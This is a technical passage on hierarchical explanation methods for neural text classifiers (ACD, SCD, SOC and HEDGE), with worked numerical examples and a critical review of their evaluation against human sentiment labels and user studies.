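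Here s is the phrase's share of the bias, |Wβᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|). Dropout layers simply scale both parts alike.

Suppose that, in the two-word text "not good", one unit receives 2 from "good", −1 from "not" and 0.6 from its bias. The method splits the bias in proportion to the absolute values of the two words' contributions, so "good" gets two thirds of it (0.4) and "not" gets one third (0.2). The unit's value then passes through a ReLU.

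| | "good" | "not" | "not good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| After the ReLU, extended CD | 2.4 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| After the ReLU, averaging over orders | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

On its own, "not" scores zero at this unit, because a ReLU has no negative output. Its damping effect on "good" appears only in the score for the phrase containing both words, which gives an interaction of −0.8. The last row uses the averaging rule that CD applies to tanh in an LSTM. That rule would divide the damping between the two words and leave no interaction.

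Singh and colleagues changed the rules for a more practical reason. Their first version used the original CD rules and performed badly on a deep CNN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Judging by eye, they found that dividing the biases made the heat maps less noisy and that the new ReLU rule stopped scores from growing unrealistically large in irrelevant parts of a picture. Neither change made much difference to the smaller models they used for SST and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

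In a network without biases or max-pooling, these rules would give exactly the network's output when every input outside the phrase is set to zero. With biases and max-pooling, the rest of the text can affect the phrase score by changing how much of each bias the phrase receives and which values max-pooling passes on. When Singh and colleagues compared CD with this zeroing method on an ImageNet network, the two looked similar in the early layers and diverged in the later ones. So the extended rules come closer to context independence than the LSTM rules do, but they don't achieve it.

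The code that Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2019) released often works unmodified on networks built from common layers. For other layers, the user may have to write a custom function.

### Growing phrases one word at a time

ACD builds its tree with a priority queue, a list from which the program always takes the items with the highest priority first.

1. Compute the CD score of every word for the class being explained, and put the words in the queue. A word's priority is its score.
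2. Take the groups with the highest priorities out of the queue and add them to the tree.
3. For each group taken out, form candidates by adding the word just before it or the word just after it. A candidate's priority is its own CD score minus the CD score of the group it extends. Put the candidates in the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree includes every word.

The parameter k controls how many groups step 2 takes at once. The paper sets it to 90 for text and 95 for images, and describes the selection as all groups "within k% of the highest-scoring group", which is ambiguous. INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a code repository from the University of Southern California, reuses Singh's helper functions, which treat k as a percentile. At k = 90, they select the groups at or above the 90th percentile of the remaining priorities. With 20 groups in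 the queue, that is usually the top two, and with ten or fewer it is only the top one, unless there are ties.

Without the stopping rule, the loop would run until the queue was empty and eventually select every unbroken phrase in the text. That would include both "not very" and "very good", which overlap and so can't both be branches of one tree. Singh's code avoids overlaps by giving each word a single group number in each round. When a growing phrase reaches another selected phrase, the two become one group, which goes one level above the higher of them. ACD can therefore join two long phrases even though candidates grow by only one word.

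The search computes far fewer CD scores than scoring every possible phrase would. A 20-word sentence needs 20 scores for its words and at most two more for each of the tree's 39 or fewer nodes. The total is at most 98, compared with 210 for all possible phrases.

Occlusion or any other function that scores groups of inputs can replace CD in the loop, and the model need not be a neural network. The choice of function affects how stable the trees are. When Singh and colleagues altered MNIST images to fool a classifier, the order in which ACD added pixels correlated at 0.59 to 0.76 with the order for the original images, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 when occlusion replaced CD.

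### Marginal gain and interaction

Singh and colleagues call a candidate's priority the CD interaction score, but it differs from the interaction score used so far, which subtracts the scores of both parts. ACD subtracts only the score of the group being extended. The priority is therefore a marginal gain, the amount that the new word adds to the phrase. For a group A and a neighbouring word w,

CD(A and w) − CD(A) = CD(w) + [CD(A and w) − CD(A) − CD(w)].

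The term in square brackets is the interaction, so the marginal gain is the word's own score plus its interaction with the group. The later chapter by Singh and colleagues obscures this difference by defining the interaction score as the combined group's score minus the score of "the original groups", which sounds as if both parts' scores were subtracted.

The difference between gain and interaction can change which words ACD joins. Suppose the neighbouring words "funny" and "moving" each score 2 and together score 4. Their interaction is zero because the network only adds their scores, but extending "funny" to include "moving" brings a gain of 2, so ACD joins them early. A word that scores −2 on its own and has an interaction of +1 with its neighbour brings a gain of −1, so ACD joins it late, even though the two words interact.

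Using the gain lets ACD rank single words and longer candidates in the same queue, because a single word's score is also a gain, measured from an empty phrase. With a pure interaction score, ACD would need a separate rule for choosing where to start.

The order of merging therefore mostly reflects which words help the chosen class. To find out whether the network combines two groups in some special way, a reader has to compare the joined phrase's score with the scores of its parts.

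### "Not very good" for each class

This example uses the made-up outputs from the first section in place of CD scores. For the positive class, they are −1 for "not", 0 for "very", 2 for "good", −1 for "not very", 3 for "very good" and −1.5 for "not very good". The tables leave out words and candidates that a selected phrase already covers.

| Round | Queue for the positive class, with priorities | Selected |
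|---|---|---|
| 1 | good (2), very (0), not (−1) | good |
| 2 | very good (3 − 2 = 1), very (0), not (−1) | very good |
| 3 | not (−1), not very good (−1.5 − 3 = −4.5) | not |

The tree first joins "very" to "good" and then attaches "not", which makes the full phrase "not very good" the root. Attaching "not" lowers the score by 4.5, of which 1 comes from "not" itself and 3.5 from its interaction with "very good".

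These scores are differences between two logits, so the scores for the negative class are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

| Round | Queue for the negative class, with priorities | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not (1), very (0), good (−2) | not |
| 2 | not very (1 − 1 = 0), very (0), good (−2) | not very |
| 3 | not very good (1.5 − 1 = 0.5), good (−2) | not very good |

"Not very" and "very" tie in round 2, so ACD selects both, but "very" adds nothing to the tree because it is already a leaf. This time the tree joins "not" to "very" and then attaches "good". It never shows "very good", so a reader wouldn't learn that the classifier treats that phrase as strongly positive.

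Both runs use the same network and scores, but changing the class changes the tree. Singh and colleagues describe ACD's hierarchies as class-specific, so in their adversarial test they averaged the results for the original and altered predictions.

Their introductory figure also uses "not very good", which the classifier in the figure labels as negative. In the figure, "very" first strengthens "good", and "not" then negates the result, as in the first tree above. With the made-up scores, explaining the negative prediction would give the second tree instead. Singh's helper functions include an option to rank groups by absolute value, which gives the first tree for either class because reversing every sign leaves the absolute values unchanged. With three or more classes, the scores for one class are no longer the negatives of those for another, so this option would not give the same tree for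 every class.

### Examples from film reviews

Singh and colleagues ran ACD on an LSTM that classified SST sentences with 86.2% accuracy. The LSTM wrongly classified as positive a review complaining that a great ensemble cast can't lift a heartfelt film out of the ordinary. In ACD's tree, "a great ensemble cast" was correctly scored as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The error appeared only where the two phrases joined. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between the phrases.

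The tree locates the error, but another possible explanation for it is that the LSTM learned no interaction between the two phrases, when it needed a negative one to let the complaint override the praise. If the first phrase scored 3 and the second −2, a model that only added them would get 1 and make the same mistake. Subtracting both phrase scores from the score of the whole would show whether the LSTM learned an interaction, but the paper doesn't report that number.

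Another tree covers a review that begins "a lackluster, unessential sequel" and then names the Disney film it follows. ACD formed the groups "unessential sequel to", "classic disney adaptation" and "peter pan", then extended the second to "classic disney adaptation of". Two of these phrases end in a preposition whose object is outside the group. A grammatical tree would not divide the sentence that way, but ACD has no information about grammar and adds whichever neighbouring word brings the largest gain.

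Trees for many sentences can also give an overall picture of a classifier. Singh and colleagues ran ACD on every sentence in SST's validation set, averaged each phrase's score over the trees in which it appeared, and listed the top phrases of each length, counting punctuation marks as words.

| Length | Among the most positive | Among the most negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pleasurable, glorious, unforgettable | nowhere, grotesque, sleep |
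| 3 | great fun. | bleak and desperate |
| 5 | an unforgettable visual panache. | fat waste of time. |
| 8 | presents it with an unforgettable visual panache. | a dull, ridiculous attempt at heart-tugging. |

The phrases all have the right sentiment. The classifier may have learned from reviewers to treat "sleep" as negative, since the word isn't negative in general. But this is an easy test because it covers only the extremes, and most of the phrases contain a word that would score strongly alone, so an additive method could have produced much the same list. The entries for different lengths also overlap. "Unforgettable" is among the top single words, "an unforgettable visual panache." is among the top phrases of length five, and a longer version appears at length eight. Some of the longer entries are harder tests, such as a twelve-word phrase beginning "actors provide scant reason to care",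 where "scant" reverses the phrase that follows.

### The user study

Singh and colleagues also tested whether ACD helps people judge a classifier, comparing it with plain CD, integrated gradients and occlusion on SST, MNIST and ImageNet. The participants were eleven graduate students at the researchers' own university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class.

In the first task, participants had to pick the more accurate of two models, the normal model and a copy with some of its weights randomly shuffled. For SST, shuffling 25% of the weights lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed explanations from both models for two sentences, one that only the first model classified correctly and one that only the second did, so participants couldn't just choose the model that got the examples right. Each participant made 36 comparisons, three for each of four methods on each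 of three datasets.

| Dataset | Picking the more accurate model | Ranking by trust |
|---|---|---|
| SST | Only ACD and CD beat guessing. ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not than CD. | ACD ranked significantly higher than all three other methods. |
| MNIST | The methods performed about equally. | ACD ranked significantly higher than occlusion only. |
| ImageNet | Only ACD beat guessing, but its leads were not significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15). | ACD ranked significantly higher than all three other methods. |

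ACD and CD use the same scoring method, but only ACD displays a hierarchy, so comparing the two is the most relevant test of the tree. On sentiment, the study shows that CD scores helped people choose a model, but not that arranging phrases in a tree helped them further. Singh and colleagues say that the hierarchy brought a benefit only on ImageNet.

It doesn't show that the tree was useless either. Each method received only 33 answers on SST, three from each participant. Even if all the answers were independent, two methods with success rates near 50% would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to pass a one-sided significance test. The answers were not independent, because everyone saw the same three sets of examples. The same sets were also reused for each method, so a participant could recognise a sentence and repeat an earlier answer. With only three sets per dataset, the results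 may also depend heavily on the examples, which the researchers had chosen to make the two models disagree as much as possible.

The task was also somewhat artificial. A network with a quarter of its weights shuffled may give visibly strange scores to ordinary words. Someone choosing between two properly trained classifiers would have fewer clues of this kind.

In the second task, participants saw explanations of one prediction from all four methods and ranked them by how much each made them trust the model. Everyone ranked three examples per dataset, nine in total. ACD's lead over every other method on SST and ImageNet had a p-value below 0.005, and its average rank on ImageNet was 3.5 out of 4. The survey instructions were to give a 1 to the most trustworthy explanation, but in the results higher ranks are better. The researchers presumably reversed the scale before they analysed the answers,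 but they don't mention this in the paper.

A high trust ranking is weaker evidence than success in the first task, because every example in the ranking task came from the better model, which had classified them all correctly. An explanation that made any prediction look reasonable would have done well, but a useful explanation should also make people doubt the model when it is wrong. ACD was also easy to recognise, since only it displayed groups at several levels, and participants may have trusted it more because it showed more detail.

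The later chapter by Singh and colleagues distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well a model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. The trust ranking measures neither. The first task relates only indirectly to both, because participants could succeed by choosing the model whose phrase scores agreed with their own reading of the sentence.

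## Phrase scores tested against human sentiment labels

The ACD study relied on the opinions of eleven students. Jin and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using people's sentiment labels for phrases in SST. They first worked out what a phrase score in a tree should measure, and concluded that neither CD nor ACD quite measures it. They then proposed two methods, SCD (sampling and contextual decomposition) and SOC (sampling and occlusion), and checked how closely each method's scores followed the labels.

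### Two requirements for a phrase score

The first requirement, non-additivity, is that the score φ(p, x) of phrase p in text x should not equal the sum of the scores of the words in p. Taken literally, this is too strong, because if a classifier simply adds its responses to "funny" and "moving", the correct score for the two together is the sum. The requirement makes more sense as a ban on methods that return the sum whatever the classifier does.

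The second requirement is context independence, meaning that φ(p, x) = φ(p, x̃) for any two texts x and x̃ that contain p. The argument for it, borrowed from game theory, is that an interaction score is wrong if the scores of the parts already include each other's effects. In the made-up example from the first section, "not" and "good" interact by −3. The output for "not good" is −2, so occlusion gives "not" a score of −2 − 2 = −4 and "good" a score of −2 − (−1) = −1. Subtracting both scores from −2 gives an interaction of +3 instead of −3, so the negation looks like reinforcement.

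Strictly, this shows only that the two phrases' scores must not depend on each other. Jin and colleagues extend this independence to the rest of the text because, in a tree built from the bottom up, they want to know what a phrase adds when it combines with any of the surrounding words. The extension is more debatable. Someone who wants to know what "very" did in one particular "not very good" might reasonably prefer its interaction with "good" while "not" stays in place.

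### Where CD and ACD depend on context

CD passes a phrase's part through an activation function σ by averaging two differences. With β for the phrase's input, γ for the input from the rest of the text and ζ for the bias, Jin and colleagues write the rule as

β′ = ½ [σ(β + γ + ζ) − σ(γ + ζ)] + ½ [σ(β + ζ) − σ(ζ)].

The first bracket contains γ, which comes from one specific sentence. This is why the phrase's share changed with its context in the earlier tanh example.

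ACD's extended rules simplify this step to β′ = σ(β), without γ. The phrase's part still depends on γ in the linear layers, because its share of each bias varies with its neighbours. Suppose "good" contributes 2 to a unit whose bias is 0.6. It receives 0.4 of that 0.6 beside a word that contributes −1, but 0.2 beside a word that contributes −4, so its part is 2.4 in one text and 2.2 in the other. The algebra proves that both methods break the requirement, but it doesn't measure by how much in a trained network.

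### Averaging over possible neighbours

To remove the dependence, Jin and colleagues replace the words around a phrase with other words that might plausibly have stood there, and average the results. They call the outcome the N-context independent importance of the phrase:

φ(p, x̂) = E [ s(x₋δ ; x̂δ) − s(x₋δ \ p ; x̂δ) ].

Here x₋δ is the text without the N-word context around the phrase, x̂δ is a sampled replacement for that context, "\ p" means the phrase is masked, and s is the classifier's logit. The expectation E averages over possible replacements. In the paper's illustration, with N = 1 and the sentence "The film is very interesting", the words on either side of "very" change from sample to sample. When N is as large as the text, the result is the phrase's average effect over all texts that contain it.

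The example values show how the averaging affects the score of "good" in "not good", assuming "not" and "very" are the only possible neighbours and are equally likely.

| Neighbour | Output with "good" | Output with "good" masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| very | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average** | | | **1** |

Ordinary occlusion uses only the first row and gives "good" a score of −1, while averaging gives +1. The neighbour's own effect cancels because the neighbour is present in both runs, but its interaction with "good" remains. The two interactions, −3 and +1, average to −1, which lowers the score from 2, the output for "good" alone, to 1.

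N also has to be large enough to cover the words that affect the phrase's score. For "good" in "not very good", N = 1 replaces "very" but leaves "not" in place in every sample. The difference is −0.5 when the sampled neighbour is "very" and −1 when it is a blank, so "good" would still get a negative score.

Most long phrases occur only once in the training texts, so Jin and colleagues did not take the replacements directly from those texts. They trained an LSTM language model on them, in both directions, and sampled the replacements from it. The sampler considers the phrase itself and any words beyond the N-word context. This makes the replacements more natural, but the score then depends on a second network. For example, if the sampler seldom put "not" before "good", the score for "good" would rise without any change in the classifier.

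### The two algorithms

SOC applies the definition directly.

1. Sample K replacements for the words around the phrase.
2. For each replacement, run the classifier once with the phrase present and once with padding tokens (meaningless fillers) in its place.
3. Average the K differences in the logit.

SOC needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any architecture, but it is slow. With K = 20, each phrase takes about 40 runs of the classifier, so a 39-node tree takes up to 1,560 runs, compared with roughly 39 for CD.

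SCD does the averaging inside the network. It keeps CD's division into a phrase part and a remainder but changes the activation rule to

β′ = E [ σ(h) − σ(h − β) ],

where h is the total input to the activation function, recorded for each sampled context. Take the tanh example again, with a phrase that contributes 2 and sampled contexts that contribute −1 and +1. The differences are 1.52 and 0.23, and SCD gives the phrase their average, 0.88. It gives the same value whichever of the two contexts the real text has.

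SCD treats multiplication in the same way, which is a larger departure from CD. In an LSTM's memory, CD discards every product that mixes the phrase with other words. SCD computes the whole product with and without the phrase and averages the difference. In the earlier memory example, where "good" and "not" met in one element, CD gave "good" 0.63. SCD would give it 0.21 in the context of "not" and 0.63 next to a neutral word, or 0.42 on average if both were equally likely. Mixed products now count towards a phrase, but only to the extent that they are typical. (In transformers, SCD leaves softmax functions whole, and for short phrases it does the same with the scaling in layer normalisation.)

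Neither algorithm has a merge rule. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) likewise criticizes CD, SCD and SOC for scoring phrases without detecting which words interact, and for not applying to general sets of words. Jin and colleagues therefore used the grammatical trees that come with SST for film reviews, and built trees for another task by using ACD's clustering procedure with their own scores.

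### The test on SST

Jin and colleagues trained two classifiers on SST-2, a one-layer LSTM that reached 82% accuracy and a 12-layer BERT that reached 92%. They left the phrase labels out of the training data so they could use them for the test. They used each method to score every phrase in the grammatical trees, then computed the Pearson correlation between its scores and the human labels (the phrase correlation). For SCD and SOC, they chose N = 10 and K = 20 as a compromise between quality and speed.

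One of the other methods, which earlier papers had neglected, runs the classifier on the phrase alone and takes its output as the score. For BERT, this meant switching off attention to all the other words. GradSHAP is an additive method that combines integrated gradients with Shapley values. The "corpus average" is defined like SOC but takes its contexts from the training texts instead of a language model. The word columns give the correlation between single-word scores and the weights in a linear classifier, the test that Murdoch and colleagues used for CD.

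| Method | BERT, phrases | BERT, words | LSTM, phrases | LSTM, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.627 | 0.565 | 0.723 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.548 | 0.566 | 0.715 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.507 | 0.540 | 0.702 |
| Phrase alone | 0.489 | 0.201 | 0.559 | 0.680 |
| Corpus average | 0.474 | 0.522 | 0.496 | 0.727 |
| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.490 | 0.649 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.305 | 0.186 | 0.250 |
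| CD | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.473 | 0.623 |

SOC clearly leads the other methods on BERT. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation in the labels that a straight-line fit to the scores would account for, is 44% for SOC, 36% for GradSHAP and 17% for plain occlusion. SOC is occlusion with sampled neighbours, so the sampling must be responsible for its gain over plain occlusion.

SCD does not do nearly as well. Although it scores phrases non-additively, it beats the additive GradSHAP by only 0.003 on BERT. In a second version of the test, Jin and colleagues averaged scores over all 2,210 test sentences, and GradSHAP led by 0.608 to 0.607. On the LSTM, scoring the phrase alone comes within 0.007 of both new methods and takes one run of the classifier, compared with about 40 for SOC. This simple method would have been good enough for that network. It also beats CD by a wide margin (0.559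 to 0.473), a comparison missing from the original CD experiments.

ACD's result on the LSTM is so low that the cause may be a poor fit between its rules and the network. The rule β′ = σ(β) suits a ReLU, which outputs zero when its input is zero. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so a phrase that contributed nothing to a gate would still be credited with an activation of 0.5.

The corpus average did well on words, which occur in many texts, but long phrases seldom recur. When one doesn't, its original context is the only one available and the method reduces to occlusion, so a sampler was necessary.

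The other datasets have no phrase labels, so Jin and colleagues could compare only single words. For BERT on relation extraction, SCD and SOC reached correlations of about 0.80, compared with 0.76 for occlusion and 0.005 for CD. For the Yelp LSTM, running the classifier on the word alone (0.79) did slightly better than SCD (0.78) or SOC (0.77).

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, take these correlations as evidence that grammar helps build trees that people can understand. The experiment can't show that, because it tested only ways of scoring phrases. Every method scored the same phrases in the same grammatical trees, so the experiment didn't compare ways of grouping them.

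### How an additive method can score so well

The example values help explain GradSHAP's strong result. Suppose annotators labelled each part of "not very good" with the classifier's output for that part alone, and the tree joins "very" to "good" first.

| Node | Label | Sum of Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −2.67 | −4.5 |
| very | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| good | 2 | 0.83 | −0.5 |
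| very good | 3 | 1.17 | −0.5 |
| not very good | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Correlation with labels** | | **0.86** | **0.50** |

The Shapley values badly understate "very good", but their correlation with the labels is 0.86 because they have the right signs and roughly the right order. An additive method that does this well on a phrase with a negation and an intensifier will do even better on the many phrases with neither. A high phrase correlation is therefore weak evidence that a method has captured how words combine.

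Phrases whose sentiment doesn't follow from their words, such as idioms, would make a harder test. In *Confirming the Non-compositionality of Idioms for Sentiment Analysis*, Hwang and Hidey used an affect dictionary to estimate each idiom's sentiment from its component words. They found no discernible relation between these estimates and the labels people had given the whole idioms. One such idiom appears in a tree that Jin and colleagues display, where SOC identified "a breath of fresh air" as a positive segment in a review that BERT classified as negative.

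Phrases that combine a positive word with a negative one would be another good source of test phrases. Kiritchenko and Mohammad, in *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities* (2018), found that the words' polarity and part of speech were not enough to predict the sentiment of most such phrases reliably. Adjectives and verbs, for example, don't always dominate. But a trained system that also used the words' sentiment scores and vectors was more than 80% accurate on two- and three-word phrases, so the phrases follow patterns that depend on the particular words. If SOC's advantage comes from capturing combinations, a phrase correlation computed only on idioms and mixed phrases would separate SOC from GradSHAP much more sharply than one computed on all of SST.

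### Sampled words or blanks

Running the LSTM on a phrase alone worked almost as well as sampling, but Jin and colleagues object that this simpler method assumes the classifier gives sensible outputs on fragments, which are quite unlike the sentences it was trained on. To show this, they trained another LSTM on the usual sentences plus single words with their labels reversed. The new model was as accurate as the original on full sentences, but the phrase-alone method's correlation fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

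This experiment is closer to a test of faithfulness than the main one. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many such tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The two LSTMs nearly fit this case, but they match only in their accuracy on sentences and, by design, differ on isolated words. The phrase-alone scores were correct in a narrow sense, since the altered LSTM does output a negative score for "good" by itself, but they were irrelevant to how it classifies reviews.

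Jin and colleagues also tried filling the context with padding tokens instead of sampled words. Sampling did much better on BERT at the same N. The correlations rose with the number of samples. They also rose with N at first and then levelled off, which the researchers took as support for their assumption that words seldom interact with distant words.

A later experiment on BERT and SST suggests the opposite. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) proposed a score called ArchAttribute, which beat SOC in their test. ArchAttribute is the output with only the phrase kept minus the output with nothing kept, or v(S) − v(∅). SOC would compute the same thing if it replaced the whole context with blanks.

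| Method | Phrase correlation on BERT, most extreme scores only |
|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.836 |
| SOC | 0.794 |
| SCD | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.737 |
| Occlusion | 0.639 |

These figures are higher than those of Jin and colleagues partly because they cover only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. Dropping the middle of a range tends to raise a correlation, and it also means that each method was judged on different phrases. Tsang and colleagues report similar results for other percentages, so the selection probably doesn't explain ArchAttribute's lead. The choice of blank might explain it, because they replaced each missing word with an underscore, whereas Jin and colleagues used padding tokens or switched off attention, and BERT may respond quite differently to each. Until someone compares the blanks directly, the evidence for sampling on BERT consists of two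 experiments that disagree. In both papers, though, SCD scores almost the same as an additive method.

### Trust rankings and extracted rules

Jin and colleagues also repeated ACD's trust ranking, but for film reviews they had all four methods colour the phrases of the same grammatical tree, so participants couldn't prefer one method because only it displayed a hierarchy. SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001) on BERT's predictions. GradSHAP's explanations are additive, so they can never show a phrase reversing the sentiment of its parts. In one negative review with two halves joined by "but", SOC and SCD showed the contrast, while CD and GradSHAP did not.

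An explanation can help people even if it is inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the explanations look worse whenever the model fails, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

The second ranking task used relation extraction, in which a classifier predicts the relation between two entities mentioned in a sentence. This task had no ready-made trees, so ACD's clustering built them. Participants ranked SCD significantly above both CD and the phrase-alone method on an LSTM (p < 10⁻⁶).

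The clustering can also extract phrases that work like rules. In a sentence that the LSTM had classified as being about siblings, Jin and colleagues kept the groups whose SCD score passed a threshold and obtained "a sister, O-Person", where "O-Person" is a placeholder for one of the two people. The same procedure with CD scores didn't find this phrase. Other extracted phrases include "chief engineer of the [ORGANIZATION]" for an organisation's top members and, from film reviews, "neither funny nor provocative" as a negative pattern. The last is the strongest example because it contains two words of praise. However, the paper doesn't measure how often the classifier follows such rules on new sentences. Murdoch and Szlam had done that for their LSTM phrases by building a classifier from them.

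### Agreement with people as evidence about a model

In the published reviews of Tsang and colleagues' NeurIPS paper, one reviewer objected to the use of SST's phrase labels. The reviewer wrote that the model might reach its predictions for different reasons from people, so a low correlation need not mean that the explanation is unfaithful. Another reviewer saw no clear link between matching the labels and being interpretable.

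The objection also applies to Jin and colleagues' test. If a classifier gets a phrase's sentiment wrong, as Arras and colleagues' LSTM did with "never a must-see film", a faithful score lowers the correlation with human labels. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human labels in such tests because a method should explain a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones.

Misreadings of this kind seem to have been fairly common in the models that Jin and colleagues tested. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) compared BERT models trained with and without SST's 155,019 labelled training phrases. Training on the phrases raised five-class accuracy on SST from 53.0% to 55.1%. On a separate set of difficult sentences, the model trained on phrases did much better on negation and on sentiment that another word strengthens or weakens.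 Leaving the phrase labels out of training was necessary for a fair test, but it probably also made the classifiers worse at the combinations that the trees should reveal. If so, even a perfectly faithful method would fall well short of a correlation of 1, by an unknown amount.

The labels also ignore context, which favours SOC over occlusion and GradSHAP just as it favoured CD over leave-one-out. A win for SOC therefore can't show that phrase scores ought to be independent of context, because the test is built on that assumption. But context independence wasn't enough to win, since running BERT on the phrase alone, without the rest of the sentence, did worse than GradSHAP.

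*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found some evidence that plausible explanations tend to be faithful. In explanations that language models wrote in words, plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness. The paper urges caution because of its small sample. The correlation is also across models, with larger and instruction-trained ones tending to do better, so it doesn't show that the more plausible of two methods for explaining the same classifier is the more faithful.

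Later work has compared SOC with other methods on the model's own behaviour. Chen and colleagues removed the top-scored words and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability (AOPC). Their own method, PE, did consistently better than SOC and was about twice as fast. But this test is also biased, because PE's word scores rely mainly on how much the output changes when a word is removed from the actual text, which is very close to what AOPC measures. SOC's scores instead describe a word's effect in typical contexts. AOPC also doesn't test SOC's phrase scores.

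### An average used to explain one prediction

Researchers usually distinguish local explanations of one prediction from global explanations of a model's general behaviour. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes their problem global. A SOC score for "good" describes how the word tends to affect the classifier's output, even when the score appears in a tree for a single review.

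In defence, they argue that the hierarchy makes these averages useful for individual predictions. They cite the human rankings and the tree's ability to show how phrases combine where additive local explanations fail entirely. They add that people can use both kinds of explanation together.

The formula for SOC supports this defence more strongly than the rankings do. At the root of the tree, the phrase is the whole text and has no neighbours to replace, so its score is the classifier's output for that text minus its output for a fully padded one. Only the scores at lower nodes are averages, so they describe what each phrase usually does rather than its effect in this particular text. If a word has an unusual effect in a particular review, the difference appears as an interaction at a higher node.

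How useful that is depends on where the node lies. Suppose a classifier usually scores "cheap" as negative but counts it as positive in "cheap tickets". The tree would show a negative score for "cheap" and a positive one for the two words together, which is easy to read. If the word that changes the meaning of "cheap" is at the other end of the sentence, the score changes only near the root, where two long phrases join, and the reader can't tell which words caused the change. An ordinary occlusion score for "cheap" in the original sentence would at least show that the word made the prediction more positive.

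## Splitting a text from the top down with the Shapley interaction index

ACD builds its tree upwards from single words, while SCD and SOC only score phrases and need a tree from elsewhere. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduced HEDGE (hierarchical explanation via divisive generation), which builds its tree from the top down. It starts with the whole text and keeps cutting it where the two sides interact least, until only single words are left. HEDGE needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any architecture.

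HEDGE decides where to split a text by measuring how two spans interact as neighbouring spans are included or left out. The score it displays for each span, however, is calculated from that span alone, without its context.

### The Shapley interaction index

Take two spans, a and b, and a set S of other spans from the same text. Their interaction in the presence of S is a difference of four outputs:

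γ(a, b, S) = v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S).

If S is empty and the empty text scores 0, this is the simple interaction score used so far. Otherwise it is the effect of adding a when b is present, minus the effect of adding a when b is absent. The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over every possible S:

φ(a, b) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × γ(a, b, S),

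where n is the number of spans, including a and b. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe an equivalent procedure that makes the weights easier to understand. Glue a and b together, put all the spans in random order, and compute γ with S as the spans that come before the glued pair. The index is the average result.

In "not very good", the remaining word comes before the pair in half of the orders and after it in the rest. HEDGE explains the predicted class, which is negative here, so the made-up outputs from the first section change sign. The full phrase now scores 1.5 and "very good" scores −3.

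| Pair | γ without the third word | γ with the third word | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| very, good | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| not, very | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

These scores do not divide up the prediction. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that the Shapley values of the single words already sum to the full output, so the interactions would have to sum to zero for the total to equal that output. In the example they sum to 2.75, plus whatever the index assigns to all three words together. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the index can therefore exaggerate interactions or give them what looks like the wrong sign. HEDGE uses the index only to rank possible cuts, so the total doesn't matter, but a wrong sign could change the ranking.

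### The search for the weakest interaction

The number of sets S doubles with every additional span. When a 20-word sentence is almost completely divided, there are up to 18 other spans and 262,144 sets for each pair. To reduce this number, HEDGE includes only the m spans nearest to the pair, on the assumption that words interact mainly with their neighbours. Chen, Zheng and Ji set m to 2. If that means one span on each side, there are four sets and 16 outputs to compute. Padding tokens replace the missing words.

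The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Treat the whole text as one span.
2. For every gap between two words of the same span, compute the index between the part of the span before the gap and the part after it.
3. Cut at the gap with the lowest index, and compute a phrase score for each of the two new spans.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every span is a single word.

A 20-word sentence has 19 possible places for the first cut, 18 for the second, and so on, or 190 in all. Evaluating each one takes 16 classifier outputs, so the search runs the classifier about 3,000 times if the program stores nothing between rounds. The paper describes HEDGE's computation as proportional to the length of the text, but that can apply only to scoring the spans, not to searching for the cuts. Chen and colleagues, a different group, measured an average of 70 seconds to build a HEDGE tree for a Yelp review on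 BERT, compared with 2 seconds for their own method, PE.

### Where HEDGE cuts "not very good"

There are no neighbouring spans at the first cut, so the index is just the simple interaction score.

| Left side | Right side | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | very good | 1.5 − 1 − (−3) | 3.5 |
| not very | good | 1.5 − 1 − (−2) | 2.5 |

HEDGE picks the lower score and cuts before "good". The second cut separates "not" from "very". (HEDGE really uses probabilities instead of logits. With these, the two scores are 0.54 and 0.47, and the first cut is the same.)

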